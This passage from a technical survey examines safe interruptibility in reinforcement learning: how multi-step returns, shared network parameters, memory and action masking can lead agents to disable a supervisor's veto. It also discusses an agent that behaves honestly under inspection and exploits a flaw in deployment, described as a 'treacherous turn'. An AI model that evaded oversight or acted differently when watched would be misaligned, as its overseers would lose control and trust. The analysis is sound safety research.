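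In the example, Bob's car would record its own distance together with Adam's braking. It would learn that braking causes delay, but it would attribute that delay to joint actions that include braking. Q-learning takes the maximum over joint actions, which assumes that Adam's car will do whatever is best for Bob's. Under that assumption, driving too close brings only a penalty. The assumption suits cooperating agents better than competing ones, which may need rules that account for each other's interests. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that if an agent predicts the others' strategies, the overrides can still affect which actions it chooses, even if its Q-values are sound.

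Joint-action learning also requires much more exploration. In the worst case, a particular joint action takes effect only if all $m$ agents explore at once and every override fails, with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^m(1-\theta)^m$. One schedule in El Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem makes both $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$ fall like $1/\sqrt[m]{n}$ over $n$ visits to a state, so the product falls like $1/n^2$, which is too fast to guarantee coverage. Using the $2m$-th root instead fixes this and gives Orseau and Armstrong's schedule when $m = 1$. With three agents and a constant of 1, $\theta$ then reaches 0.9 only after a million visits. The theorem's other schedule, based on the logarithm of time, does provide coverage.

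### Recording only one's own action

Independent learners need smaller tables, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners can fail to be safely interruptible even with Q-learning. In their counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Overrides force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1.

Suppose the second agent currently prefers 0 and chooses at random on 10% of steps. Without overrides, it chooses 0 on 95% of steps, so the first agent's entry for 0 approaches 0.95. At $\theta = 0.9$, the second agent's choice of 0 takes effect on only 9.5% of steps, and the entry falls towards 0.095. The first agent has recorded its own action correctly, but it wrongly attributes the effect of its partner's overrides to the game itself.

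Even joint-action learners may settle on a different outcome because of overrides. The game has two good outcomes, with both agents choosing 0 or both choosing 1, and overrides change how often each entry is updated.

### When an agent can discard interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues repair independent learning by adding a signal after each step, from which every agent learns whether an override took effect on any of them. If one did, they all skip the update. In the matching game, the agents then update only on steps where the second agent acted freely, so the first agent's entry for 0 returns to 0.95.

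The repair is sound because the supervisor decides whether to interrupt before the agents choose their actions. Whether a step is kept depends on the situation and on chance, not on the actions the agents were about to take or the state they would reach. The remaining steps therefore have the same distribution of outcomes as steps without supervision.

If the decision to discard a step depends on where the step led, the remaining records are misleading. An agent that discards every transition into a particular state will conclude that the state is unreachable and overestimate the probability of reaching other states.

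*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent deletes every episode that was interrupted. Action $b$ is worth $\gamma/2$ at the start and action $a$ is worth $\gamma/3$, so the agent should choose $b$. After $a$, the agent may reach a state in which a supervisor always interrupts it. Deleting those episodes leaves only the ones in which $a$ led to a better state, so the estimate for $a$ rises to $2\gamma/3$. The agent then prefers $a$, which makes interruptions more likely. The bias remains if the supervisor interrupts with a constant probability that is high but below 1. If the deleted episodes had led to the better state, the estimate would have been too low.

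A one-step Q-learner can avoid this by deleting only the step on which the supervisor acted and keeping the step that led there. The agent still learns how often it reaches the supervised state, and it learns that state's value from the times when the override failed.

This also works for the veto in room $s$, even though the trigger depends on the agent's proposal. If the learner discards the steps on which the supervisor replaced X, the remaining proposals of X all earned 1, so X keeps its correct value. The learner keeps the step that took it into the room, so L is worth 1 too. It loses only the information about N that the vetoed steps would have provided. However, discarding vetoed steps can fail when there are several agents or several controls.

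### One agent with several controls

By inference, the same reasoning applies to a single agent that chooses several parts of an action at once. Suppose a car chooses both its speed (fast or slow) and its steering (turn or straight). It earns a reward of 1 for turning fast, 0 for going straight fast, and 0.6 for driving slowly, whether or not it turns. Its steering policy is to turn 90% of the time. A supervisor changes fast to slow in 90% of the cases where the car proposes a fast turn, but never changes the steering.

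To save memory, the designers might give the speed and the steering separate tables. The speed table then has to average over whatever the steering does:

| What the learner records | Value of fast | Value of slow | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only, with no veto | 0.90 | 0.60 | Fast |
| The proposed speed | 0.58 | 0.60 | Slow |
| The executed speed | 0.47 | 0.60 | Slow |
| The proposed speed, without vetoed steps | 0.47 | 0.60 | Slow |
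| The executed speed and steering together | 1 when turning, 0 when straight | 0.60 | Fast, with a turn |

Recording the executed speed isn't enough, because the veto has changed how often driving fast is combined with a turn. The car proposes a turn on 90% of its attempts to drive fast, but only a tenth of those fast turns are executed. Turns make up only $0.09/0.19$, or 47%, of the executed fast steps. The record makes driving fast look worse because it contains too many cases of driving straight.

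Discarding vetoed steps leaves the same unbalanced sample. If the supervisor had instead taken control on 90% of all steps, regardless of what the car proposed, discarding those steps would have left the proportion of turns at 90% and the value of fast at 0.90. Discarding steps does not correct for the veto because the veto depends on the combination of speed and steering, while each table contains only one of them.

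A joint table avoids the problem by storing the result under the combination that took effect. When the supervisor slows a turn, the learner updates the entry for a slow turn and leaves the entry for a fast turn at 1. But joint tables grow quickly. A robot arm with six joints and five settings for each would need 15,625 entries per state, compared with 30 for separate tables.

If the designers know the override probability, they can keep separate tables and give more weight to the combinations that the supervisor usually blocks. Counting each fast turn that gets through ten times restores the value of fast:

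$$\frac{10 \times 0.09 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0}{10 \times 0.09 + 0.10} = 0.90$$

To weight the right steps, the learner must still observe the steering when it updates the speed table. Neither method works if the supervisor blocks every fast turn, just as with a perfect veto on a single action.

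## Neural networks, multi-step returns and memory

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes one-step backups and a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and often uses multi-step backups, and some agents also have a memory. Each of these changes can let overrides influence the learned policy, even if the algorithm is based on Q-learning and the learner records executed actions.

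### Returns that include the supervisor's actions

An $n$-step return adds up the rewards of $n$ steps before it turns to an estimate:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} r_{t+j}\,\gamma^{j} \;+\; \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

With $n = 1$ this is Q-learning's target. A larger $n$ carries information about a reward back several steps in one update. The target also depends less on the network's estimates, which are poor early in training. But every reward after the first depends on the later actions that were carried out, including the supervisor's.

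In the small task at $\theta = 0.9$, suppose the agent enters $s$ and always proposes X. The two-step return for L is 1 when X takes effect and 0 when N does, so the value of L settles at 0.1 instead of 1. D is still worth 0.8, so the agent disables the veto. Like empirical Sarsa, it avoids the room even though its value for X in $s$ is correct.

*Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Dabney and Munos, 2019) describes how, when the learner evaluates a fixed policy, such uncorrected returns converge to the value of alternating between one step of that policy and $n-1$ steps of the behaviour policy (the one that generated the data). Under a veto, the behaviour policy includes the supervisor. With $n = 5$, the loss from a veto therefore distorts the choices one to four steps before it, but not the choice five steps before.

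Uncorrected returns are common. Rowland and colleagues note that Rainbow and R2D2, two leading agents of the time, used them and outperformed agents with corrected returns. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports that almost all methods that learn from images with multi-step returns leave out the correction when they sample stored experience. Multi-step returns are still used, for example in *SACn* (2025), which adds them to a popular algorithm for continuous control.

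Leaving out the correction often does little harm in ordinary training. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that two of the algorithms it tested performed no worse overall without corrections, although corrections seemed to help early on. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that uncorrected returns improved learning even from a fixed set of data collected by another agent. But no supervisor in these experiments persistently replaced the action the learner considered best.

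Peng's Q(λ) averages uncorrected returns of every length, and a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the longer ones get. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) show in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* that the method reaches the optimum if the behaviour policy gradually follows the policy that picks the highest-valued actions. If the behaviour policy $\mu$ stays fixed, the method instead converges to the values of the best policy of the form $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\pi$, where $\pi$ can be any policy.

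A supervised agent's behaviour cannot follow its preferences in this way, because the supervisor keeps changing X to N. For an agent that always proposes X in $s$, the formula gives L a value of $1 - \lambda\theta$. At $\theta = 0.9$, D has a higher value than L once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.22. As $\theta$ rises to 1, the agent eventually disables the veto for any $\lambda$ above 0.2.

### What the corrections cost

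Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, write the main corrections in a common form. The target for the first action is

$$Q(s_0,a_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_t)\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy whose values the agent wants to learn. Each $\delta_t$ is the error that step $t$ reveals in the current estimates. The factors $c_t$, called traces, determine how much of that error reaches the first action. If one trace is 0, nothing after that point has any effect.

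The methods differ in their traces:

| Method | Trace for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Watkins's Q(λ) | $\lambda$ if $a$ has the highest value, otherwise 0 |
| Tree backup | $\lambda\,\pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Importance weights | $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$ |
| Retrace | $\lambda \min\bigl(1,\ \pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)\bigr)$ |

If $\pi$ always picks the highest-valued action, Watkins's method, tree backup and Retrace are identical. *TBQ(σ)* (2019) notes this for tree backup and Retrace. All three cut the return at the first action that $\pi$ would not have taken, which includes any override that changes the action.

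To see the difference in the small task, set $\theta = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the estimate for X in $s$ has so far reached 0.7. The target for L is then:

| Backup | When X takes effect | When N takes effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two steps, uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Importance weights | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cut at the override | 1 | 0.7 | 0.73 |

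Once the estimate for X reaches 1, every method except the uncorrected one gives L its correct value. Importance weights make the average target correct immediately, but individual targets vary widely, as they do for policy-gradient learners. Rowland and colleagues say these weights are often too unstable to use. Cutting the return at the override keeps the targets steady, but it hardly improves on the one-step backup, because nine in ten returns end there.

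The formulas of Munos and colleagues show how quickly interruptions can remove the advantage of long returns. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the error in a fixed policy's values must fall to 1% of its initial size. With complete returns, one sweep over all the entries is enough if each update averages many returns. One-step updates may need about 460 sweeps. If the supervisor can override any step and the learner cuts the return each time, the figure is about 50 sweeps at $\theta = 0.1$ and more than 400 at $\theta = 0.9$.

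Daley, White and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that once a trace is cut to zero, later steps cannot restore it. If a supervisor corrects a robot once near the start of a long task, the robot learns nothing directly from the rest of the run about the choices it made before the correction. Daley and colleagues develop methods that set each trace from several past steps together.

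Like importance weights, Retrace needs $\mu$, which here includes the supervisor's overrides. Suppose a policy in $s$ proposes X 95% of the time and N 5%, and the learner is estimating that same policy's values. Under the veto, N takes effect 90.5% of the time, so its trace should be $0.05/0.905$, or about 0.06. A program that used the agent's own probability for $\mu$ would compute $0.05/0.05 = 1$ and leave the return uncut, so the overrides would still affect the learned values despite the correction. Munos and colleagues suggest estimating $\mu$ from the data when it is unknown, while Tree backup and Watkins's method don't need it.

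The convergence proof for Retrace also applies less well to a veto than the proof for one-step Q-learning does. Munos and colleagues prove that the average update converges to $Q^*$ whatever the behaviour policy, given suitable starting values. For learning from individual runs, they add a technical condition on how the behaviour policy and $\pi$ interact. It holds, for example, if the highest-valued action is equally likely to take effect in every state. A veto in one room makes these probabilities unequal, because X takes effect there one time in ten while preferred actions elsewhere almost always do. The condition might still hold for other reasons, but a designer cannot assume it does. Munos and colleagues list removing the condition as an open question.

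Some newer methods accept bias to avoid cutting so many returns short. The α-Retrace method of Rowland and colleagues learns about a mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the desired policy and $1-\alpha$ to the behaviour policy. In the small task at $\theta = 0.9$, the value of L is then $0.1 + 0.9\alpha$, so the agent disables the veto if $\alpha$ is below about 0.78. Their C-trace method adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep the returns at a chosen length. Frequent overrides shorten the returns, so C-trace would presumably lower $\alpha$, which increases the bias.

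One-step backups avoid these problems, but they learn more slowly. Munos and colleagues tested several methods on 60 Atari games without overrides. Retrace and tree backup scored far higher than one-step Q-learning early in training and kept their lead. However, in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, 20-step returns considerably reduced performance on simulated control tasks.

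### Shared parameters

Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. When the network can't fit all its data exactly, it fits the most frequent cases best, and overrides affect which cases are most frequent.

For example, suppose a robot lifts heavy and light parcels equally often, and its network can't distinguish between them. A fast lift is worth 1 for heavy parcels and 0.4 for light ones, and a slow lift is worth 0.6 for both. Without supervision, the network values a fast lift at the average, 0.7, and the robot lifts everything fast. Now a supervisor changes 90% of the fast lifts of heavy parcels to slow ones. The value of a fast lift becomes

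$$\frac{0.1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.4}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.45$$

and the robot switches to slow lifts. It has adapted to the override although it recorded every executed action correctly and used one-step targets. Each update also satisfies the condition set by El Mhamdi and colleagues, because the effect of a given record doesn't depend on $\theta$. But the number of records of each kind does, and with shared parameters that changes the values the network settles on. A larger network that could tell the parcels apart would remove this particular error.

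In their conclusion, El Mhamdi and colleagues raise the related concern that a neural network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. Deep reinforcement learning usually trains on random samples of stored experience, a technique called experience replay. If a supervisor always sends a robot back to its charging bay, for instance, the stored experience will contain many views of the bay. They propose sampling more often from periods when the agents have gone a long time without an interruption, and expect this to solve the problem. They did not test whether the overfitting occurs or whether the remedy works.

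The remedy would reduce the number of charging-bay samples but would not help with the parcels. If parcels arrive in random order, the time since the last override is unrelated to the weight of the next parcel, so fast lifts of heavy parcels would remain ten times rarer than fast lifts of light ones.

### Values for actions that never take effect

If a veto never fails, a table keeps its starting value for the blocked action. A network instead estimates that value by extrapolating from other actions and states, so the estimate can change whenever the network learns something else.

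Suppose N, Y and X in room $s$ are motor speeds of 0, 1 and 2, and the network fits a straight line through the values of the two speeds it can test. Early in training, its value for Y may be only 0.3. The line then gives X a value of 0.6, so L is worth 0.6 and the agent disables the veto. Once its value for Y reaches the correct 0.6, the line gives X a value of 1.2, and the agent starts entering the room, although X has never taken effect.

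A real network fits more complicated curves, so its estimate could be too high or too low. If the supervisor blocks several actions, Q-learning uses the highest of their estimates, which is likely to be an overestimate. A perfect veto keeps the agent from correcting it.

### Agents that remember being overridden

The proofs assume that the agent can see the complete state. When it can't, designers often use a recurrent policy, a network with an internal memory that it updates at every step. This memory can also reveal an override, for example when the policy commanded a left turn and the next observation shows a right turn. The policy can then behave differently for the rest of the run.

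This can be worthwhile for a learner that maximises its actual return. Suppose the supervisor of room $s$ works on half of all days, chosen at random, and vetoes X every time. The agent runs ten episodes a day and remembers what has happened since the morning. Choosing D every time earns 8 per day. The agent does better by trying L and X in the first episode and switching to D only if the supervisor steps in. It then earns 7.2 on supervised days and 10 on the others, an average of 8.6.

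If developers tested this agent with the veto switched off, it would enter the room every time and look safely interruptible. It would still fail the formal definition, which compares the agent with the optimum after every history, including those with a recent override. A practical test would therefore have to override the agent, then stop overriding it and observe what it does.

Conrad and colleagues ran experiments with this sequence of events, though they wanted to know how well an agent recovers. They simulated a drone flying to a destination among ten other moving aircraft. It could track at most three of them, using data that updated intermittently and was sometimes missing, and it saw the direction of its destination for only 5 steps in every 45. The drone needed memory, since a policy without it reached the destination in only about 10% of episodes, even with three other aircraft.

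The researchers trained recurrent policies with proximal policy optimisation for 5 million steps. The proportion of episodes with an override rose from zero to half over the first 2 million steps. Each override began at a random time and lasted 5 to 20 steps (0.5 to 2 seconds). Four types of supervisor took part in training, and a fifth, which held the drone's heading, appeared only in tests.

To measure the damage, Conrad and colleagues flew pairs of missions with identical starting conditions, one with an override and one without. They counted a success as lost if the drone reached its destination without the override but failed with it. They left out pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of its end, so that the results would not reflect the supervisor's own mistakes. For a standard recurrent policy, overrides of 10 and 20 steps had these effects:

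| Supervisor | Behaviour | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | Steers away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft | 25–30% |
| Handcrafted | Follows simple avoidance rules, using the drone's own observations | 18–23% |
| Hold-heading | Flies straight on, as if the radio link had failed | 18–23% |
| Maximum separation | Turns away from the nearest aircraft | about 18% |
| Oracular | Knows every aircraft's true position and steers safely towards the destination | the lowest rate |

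One long override did more harm than several short ones. In a separate test, a single override of 20 steps reduced successes by 48%, while four overrides of 5 steps reduced them by about 30%.

Part of the harm came from the drone's memory rather than its new position. The researchers put the memory of an overridden drone into a matching drone that had flown undisturbed, and this alone raised the later collision rate by 4.6%. Erasing the memory at the end of the override made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

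Conrad and colleagues then gave the policy, as extra inputs, its own previous proposal and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Three network designs that used these inputs in different ways reduced the collision rate after an override from 15% to 4–6% and lost successes from 23% to 7–14%, without making undisturbed flights worse. When a human operator intervened, lost successes fell from about 65% to 21–25%. That test involved one operator and 40 episodes per design, and the researchers call for more training runs and more realistic simulations.

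These figures measure recovery, and don't show whether the drone would prevent overrides if it could. During training, the timing of an override didn't depend on anything the drone did, so it couldn't make an override less likely by taking a different route.

The training method itself would not remove the incentive to avoid overrides. Conrad and colleagues excluded overridden steps from the part of the update that credits the policy's proposals, because the drone hadn't carried them out. But the network that estimates future returns still learned from every step, and choices made before an override received credit or blame for what followed. In the small task at $\theta = 0.9$, this scheme would give L an average return of at most 0.6, whether the agent then proposed X or Y, so the agent would learn to choose D.

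The override signal helps the drone recover, but in an environment with an off switch, a policy trained to maximise its return could use the same signal to decide when disabling the switch is worthwhile. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by giving the signal to the learning rule instead of the policy.

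## Working around a block without avoiding supervision

A supervisor who forbids one action usually wants the agent to find another, but a Q-learner that records executed actions can be safely interruptible and still do its job badly while a veto lasts. In the small task at $\theta = 0.9$, it enters room $s$, proposes X and earns an average of 0.1 per episode, although Y would earn 0.6 there and would not be vetoed.

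### Repeating a forbidden action

*I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) studied agents whose environment rejects some of their actions. In one task, an agent looks for the exit of a maze of coloured rooms. It has 15 actions, but only three work in any given room, and a rejected action leaves it where it was. A standard deep Q-learning agent reached the exit only 20% of the time. It usually mastered one room and kept trying forbidden actions in the others. In a text-based game with 46 possible commands, most of which the game rejected, it succeeded about half the time.

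Seurin and colleagues cite Orseau and Armstrong's theorem to support their hypothesis that Q-learning ignores such rejections. But the theorem concerns executed actions, and this learner records the rejected proposal. It treats a rejection as a wasted step that brings no reward and leads back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a forbidden action is therefore worth 99% as much as the best permitted one. The failure comes from slow learning. The agent would eventually learn to prefer the permitted action, but a neural network needs many examples to separate two values that close.

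Their remedy pushes the value of each forbidden action at least 0.1 below the value of every permitted one. A second network predicts which actions are permitted. The agent then made fewer attempts at forbidden actions and learned faster. But in room $s$, the remedy would push the value of X below that of N. The best remaining action would be Y, so L would be worth 0.6 and the agent would disable the veto. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because neither task let the agent switch the rejections off.

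Langlois and Everitt also see a case for letting the agent persist, because its repeated attempts expose a flawed reward function. An agent that switches to Y stops triggering vetoes, so it looks to its supervisor like one whose reward function was right all along. An agent can also adapt to inspection. Langlois and Everitt describe the evolution strategy's policy, which completes the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, as a kind of "treacherous turn".

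The better behaviour depends on why the supervisor stepped in. If the reward function is wrong, repeated proposals are useful evidence, provided somebody reads the record and can correct the reward. But suppose a supervisor forbids fast driving in one aisle because the floor is wet. The reward function may be fine in that case. The robot should drive slowly, and the supervisor would learn nothing from more requests to drive fast.

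### Adaptation and avoidance are separate

A learner can adapt locally without avoiding supervision, or avoid supervision without adapting locally:

| | Keeps proposing the blocked action | Proposes a permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Submits to supervision | Q-learning that records executed actions, with coverage | Q-learning with a mask on its choices only |
| Avoids supervision | Empirical Sarsa | Return maximisers, and Q-learning that records proposed actions |

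At $\theta = 0.9$, all the learners in the bottom row choose D. Their behavior differs only if exploration takes them into $s$, where empirical Sarsa proposes X and the others propose Y.

A supervisor who objects to a single action often wants the behaviour in the top right cell. Masking can produce this behaviour without losing safe interruptibility, unlike copying a cautious mentor.

### Masking the choice but not the backup

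A mask is a list $M(s)$ of the actions permitted in each state. The agent can use it to choose an action and leave it out of the value update:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in M(s_t)} Q(s_t,a), \qquad \text{target} = r_t + \gamma \max_{a' \in A} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

The agent chooses only among the permitted actions, but its learning target is computed over the full set $A$. In room $s$, the mask permits Y and N. Suppose the table already contains the correct value of 1 for X. The target then gives L a value of 1 too, so the agent takes L and enters the room. It can't choose X there, so it takes Y and earns 0.6, when R would have earned it 0.7 and D 0.8.

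Designers could also apply the mask to the backup, to both, or to neither. With the veto at $\theta = 0.9$ and correct values for every executed action, these options give:

| Where the mask applies | Value of L | First choice | Proposal if in $s$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | L | X | 0.1 |
| The choice only | 1 | L | Y | 0.6 |
| The backup only | 0.6 | D | X | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.6 | D | Y | 0.8 |

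The four options reproduce the four cells of the earlier table. Masking the choice produces local adaptation, and masking the backup produces avoidance. If D were unavailable, the agents in the last two rows would choose R instead.

An agent can still be safely interruptible if the mask applies only to its choices, because the mask then works like an override built into the agent and the update doesn't use it. If the supervisor withdraws the veto and clears the mask, the agent proposes X in the next episode. Developers also keep some of the evidence they would have had if the agent had continued to propose X. Its table still values X at 1 and Y at 0.6, so they can see that the reward function favours a forbidden action, even though the supervisor no longer has to veto anything.

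The drawback is that the agent plans as if it could take X. If Y earned nothing, the agent would still enter the room in every episode and earn nothing, although R would earn it 0.7. R may also be harmless. The robot that may not drive fast through the wet aisle could reasonably take another aisle, and its supervisor might prefer that. The value update doesn't distinguish this detour from disabling a camera, since both are alternatives to L with their own values.

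Designers who would accept R but not D could mask the backup too and forbid D outright. The agent would then choose R and earn 0.7. But the designers would have to list every action that weakens supervision, and any action they overlooked could be as attractive as D is here.

The mask also has to match what triggers the override. In Langlois and Everitt's task, the supervisor aborts a real attempt if the agent exploits the flaw in simulation. Starting from correct Q-values, a mask on the choice would give these expected rewards:

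| Where the mask forbids exploiting the flaw | What the agent does after choosing reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reality only | Proposes honest work, but the supervisor aborts it | −2.6 |
| Simulation only | Passes the inspection and exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
| Both | Passes the inspection and works honestly | 1.8 |

Masking only the simulation reproduces the evolution strategy's deceptive policy, although the learner never had an incentive to deceive. Masking the backup as well gives the behaviour the supervisor wants, and here it would do no harm, because the ban applies everywhere and the agent has nothing to gain by going elsewhere.

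### The blocked action still needs a value

Leaving the mask out of the backup helps only if the table has a good value for X. If the entry for X is stuck at 0, as with a perfect veto, the agent ends up disabling the veto.

The mask makes this problem worse by removing a source of experience. With a veto at $\theta = 0.9$, the supervisor fails to block one proposal of X in ten, and the agent can learn from those executions. A masked agent never proposes X, so it loses that experience. Designers would have to lift the mask and the veto together on some visits, or get X's value from a simulator or earlier records. If they lifted both on 1% of visits, an agent that already preferred X would execute it about ten times in 1,000 visits, which is unacceptable if a single execution would be a catastrophe.

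### What published masking methods do

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) compared masking only the choice, which they call Safe Policy Extraction, with masking the backup as well. They describe masking only the choice as common but treat the resulting behaviour as a defect. In their example, an unsafe path has a return of 3, a safe path that branches off from it late has a return of 1, and a separate safe path has a return of 2. An agent that masks only its choices heads down the unsafe path, is blocked, and ends up on the branch with a return of 1, while an agent that also masks the backup takes the separate path with a return of 2.

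This example has the same structure as X, Y and R in the small task, and the conclusion is correct if the constraint is permanent and the agent can't remove it. The example has no counterpart to D. If it had a path that disabled the constraint and still returned more than 2, masking the backup would favour that path unless the mask also excluded it.

Kalweit and colleagues then trained simulated cars to change lanes on a motorway. The reward depended on how close a car came to its desired speed, and the constraints covered safe distances, a keep-right rule and the number of lane changes. Every method learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps, collected by a policy that chose actions at random. Masking only the choice gave the worst result, with the car staying in its starting lane in all ten training runs. When the backup was masked too, cars drove close to the desired speed and satisfied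 every constraint. An agent that plans as if the mask didn't exist can therefore lose most of its performance on the task.

Other methods also build the mask into learning. The deep Q-learning variant in *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers only valid actions in its learning target, as does the one Krasowski and colleagues describe. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) notes that policy-gradient methods both enforce the mask and include it in the update.

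Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that the usual update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The update therefore improves the return the agent gets with the mask in place. In the small task, that return is 0.6 for L, so a learner using this update would choose D.

They also tested a "naive" version, which uses the mask to sample actions but ignores it when computing the gradient. This version wouldn't stop the agent from avoiding supervision, although it resembles masking the choice and not the backup. Because the agent can't take X, the return that follows L is still at most 0.6, and the update credits L with that return.

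In their experiments, agents harvested resources in a strategy game. Agents with the usual mask averaged the target score of 40 points on all four map sizes. Agents penalized for invalid actions mostly failed on the three larger maps. Naive masking matched or beat the usual mask on three of the maps, but on the largest it took 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for the usual mask. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found the usual mask clearly better in the full game.

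Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. The average score fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, where agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. This resembles a test of safe interruptibility, but the masked actions were still useless without the mask, whereas removing the veto in room $s$ makes the best action available.

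The same difference limits what we can learn about vetoes from most research on masking. The rules of a game usually block actions that would achieve nothing, so leaving those actions out of the backup doesn't change the best value. A veto matters most when it blocks the action the reward function ranks highest. The experiments by Kalweit and colleagues come closer to this case, but they measured speed and rule violations, and the cars had no way to remove their constraints. The claim that masking only the choice prevents avoidance of supervision is therefore based on the update rule, not on a direct test.

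### How the agent learns what is blocked

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that masking requires a way to determine which actions are valid at every step, which many deployed systems lack. An agent trained with a mask doesn't learn to do without it, because its network never has to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't.

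Letting the agent discover the blocks by itself has a different drawback. If an action fails in the states the agent visits, the network also makes it less likely in states the agent hasn't reached. An agent walking down a corridor learns that "descend" is useless, and may hardly ever try it when it finally reaches a staircase. For $n$ actions that start out equally likely, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the action's probability in the new state is at most

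$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ is the suppression accumulated so far. With ten actions and $K = 5$, the probability falls from 10% to less than 0.07%. An agent that learns from vetoes could similarly give up X in rooms where the supervisor would allow it.

One solution is to train with the true mask while teaching the network to predict it. Agents scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. Under a veto, a wrong prediction matters more than this small difference suggests, because it could let through the one action the supervisor wanted to stop. The veto should therefore stay in place even when agents use a predicted mask.

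*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) treats finding an unknown mask as a separate learning problem. It argues against handling permission and reward in the same way, because permission is deterministic and reward is random. If the supervisor's rule is fixed, a single veto is enough to show that X is blocked in $s$. This suggests using vetoes to update the mask and executed actions to update the values. The agent would still have to be told when the supervisor withdraws a veto, or try X again occasionally. Otherwise it would keep choosing Y after X was allowed again.

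It also matters which part of the agent receives the mask. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, makes the mask part of the state, penalises any move outside it and ends the attempt. Its formal model allows the agent's action to affect the next mask. In the small task, a Q-learner with this representation would learn that the room is worth 1 when the mask permits every action and 0.6 when it excludes X. The learner would adapt to the block within the room, but these values would also favour D, which leads to the unblocked room. To prevent this, designers would have to give the mask to the rule that picks actions and keep it out of the states whose values the agent learns.

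### Whisky and worn-out motors

A learner that ignores every change to its actions will also ignore damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested this with a small version of the Whisky-Gold task by Leike and colleagues. The agent crosses a grid four cells wide and two high to reach a goal. A bottle of whisky is on the direct route, and drinking it takes away most of the agent's control over its actions. In this version, 80% of the random actions that follow a drink point away from the goal.

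Only empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, and both disabled the switch in the off-switch task. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still take its best action there, so drinking appears harmless. Masking the agent's choices wouldn't help, because the backup still wouldn't account for the loss of control.

An agent can get both tasks right only if its designers decide which changes to its actions count as overrides and which as part of the environment. If the learner records the action it chose before the whisky changed it, the randomness becomes part of the environment's dynamics and Q-learning avoids the bottle. When a supervisor intervenes, the agent should still record the executed action.

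Suppose a worn motor turns X into N half the time in both rooms of the small task, and the supervisor also vetoes X in $s$ with $\theta = 0.9$. An agent that always records the executed action values X at 1, keeps entering $s$, and earns 0.05 per episode on average. If it instead records its own proposal when the motor fails and the executed action when the supervisor intervenes, the value of X falls to 0.5 in both rooms, so L is worth 0.6 and D 0.4. The agent then chooses R for 0.7, which would also be the right choice with a worn motor and no supervisor.

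To do this, the learner has to know why its action changed, and the cause may not fit neatly into either category. Seurin and colleagues mention robots that limit their own motors to prevent overheating. If the designers class this limit as an override, the robot will keep overloading its motors and being slowed down. If they class it as part of the environment, the robot can learn to pace itself, but it will also have an incentive to block the temperature sensor if the sensor is within reach.
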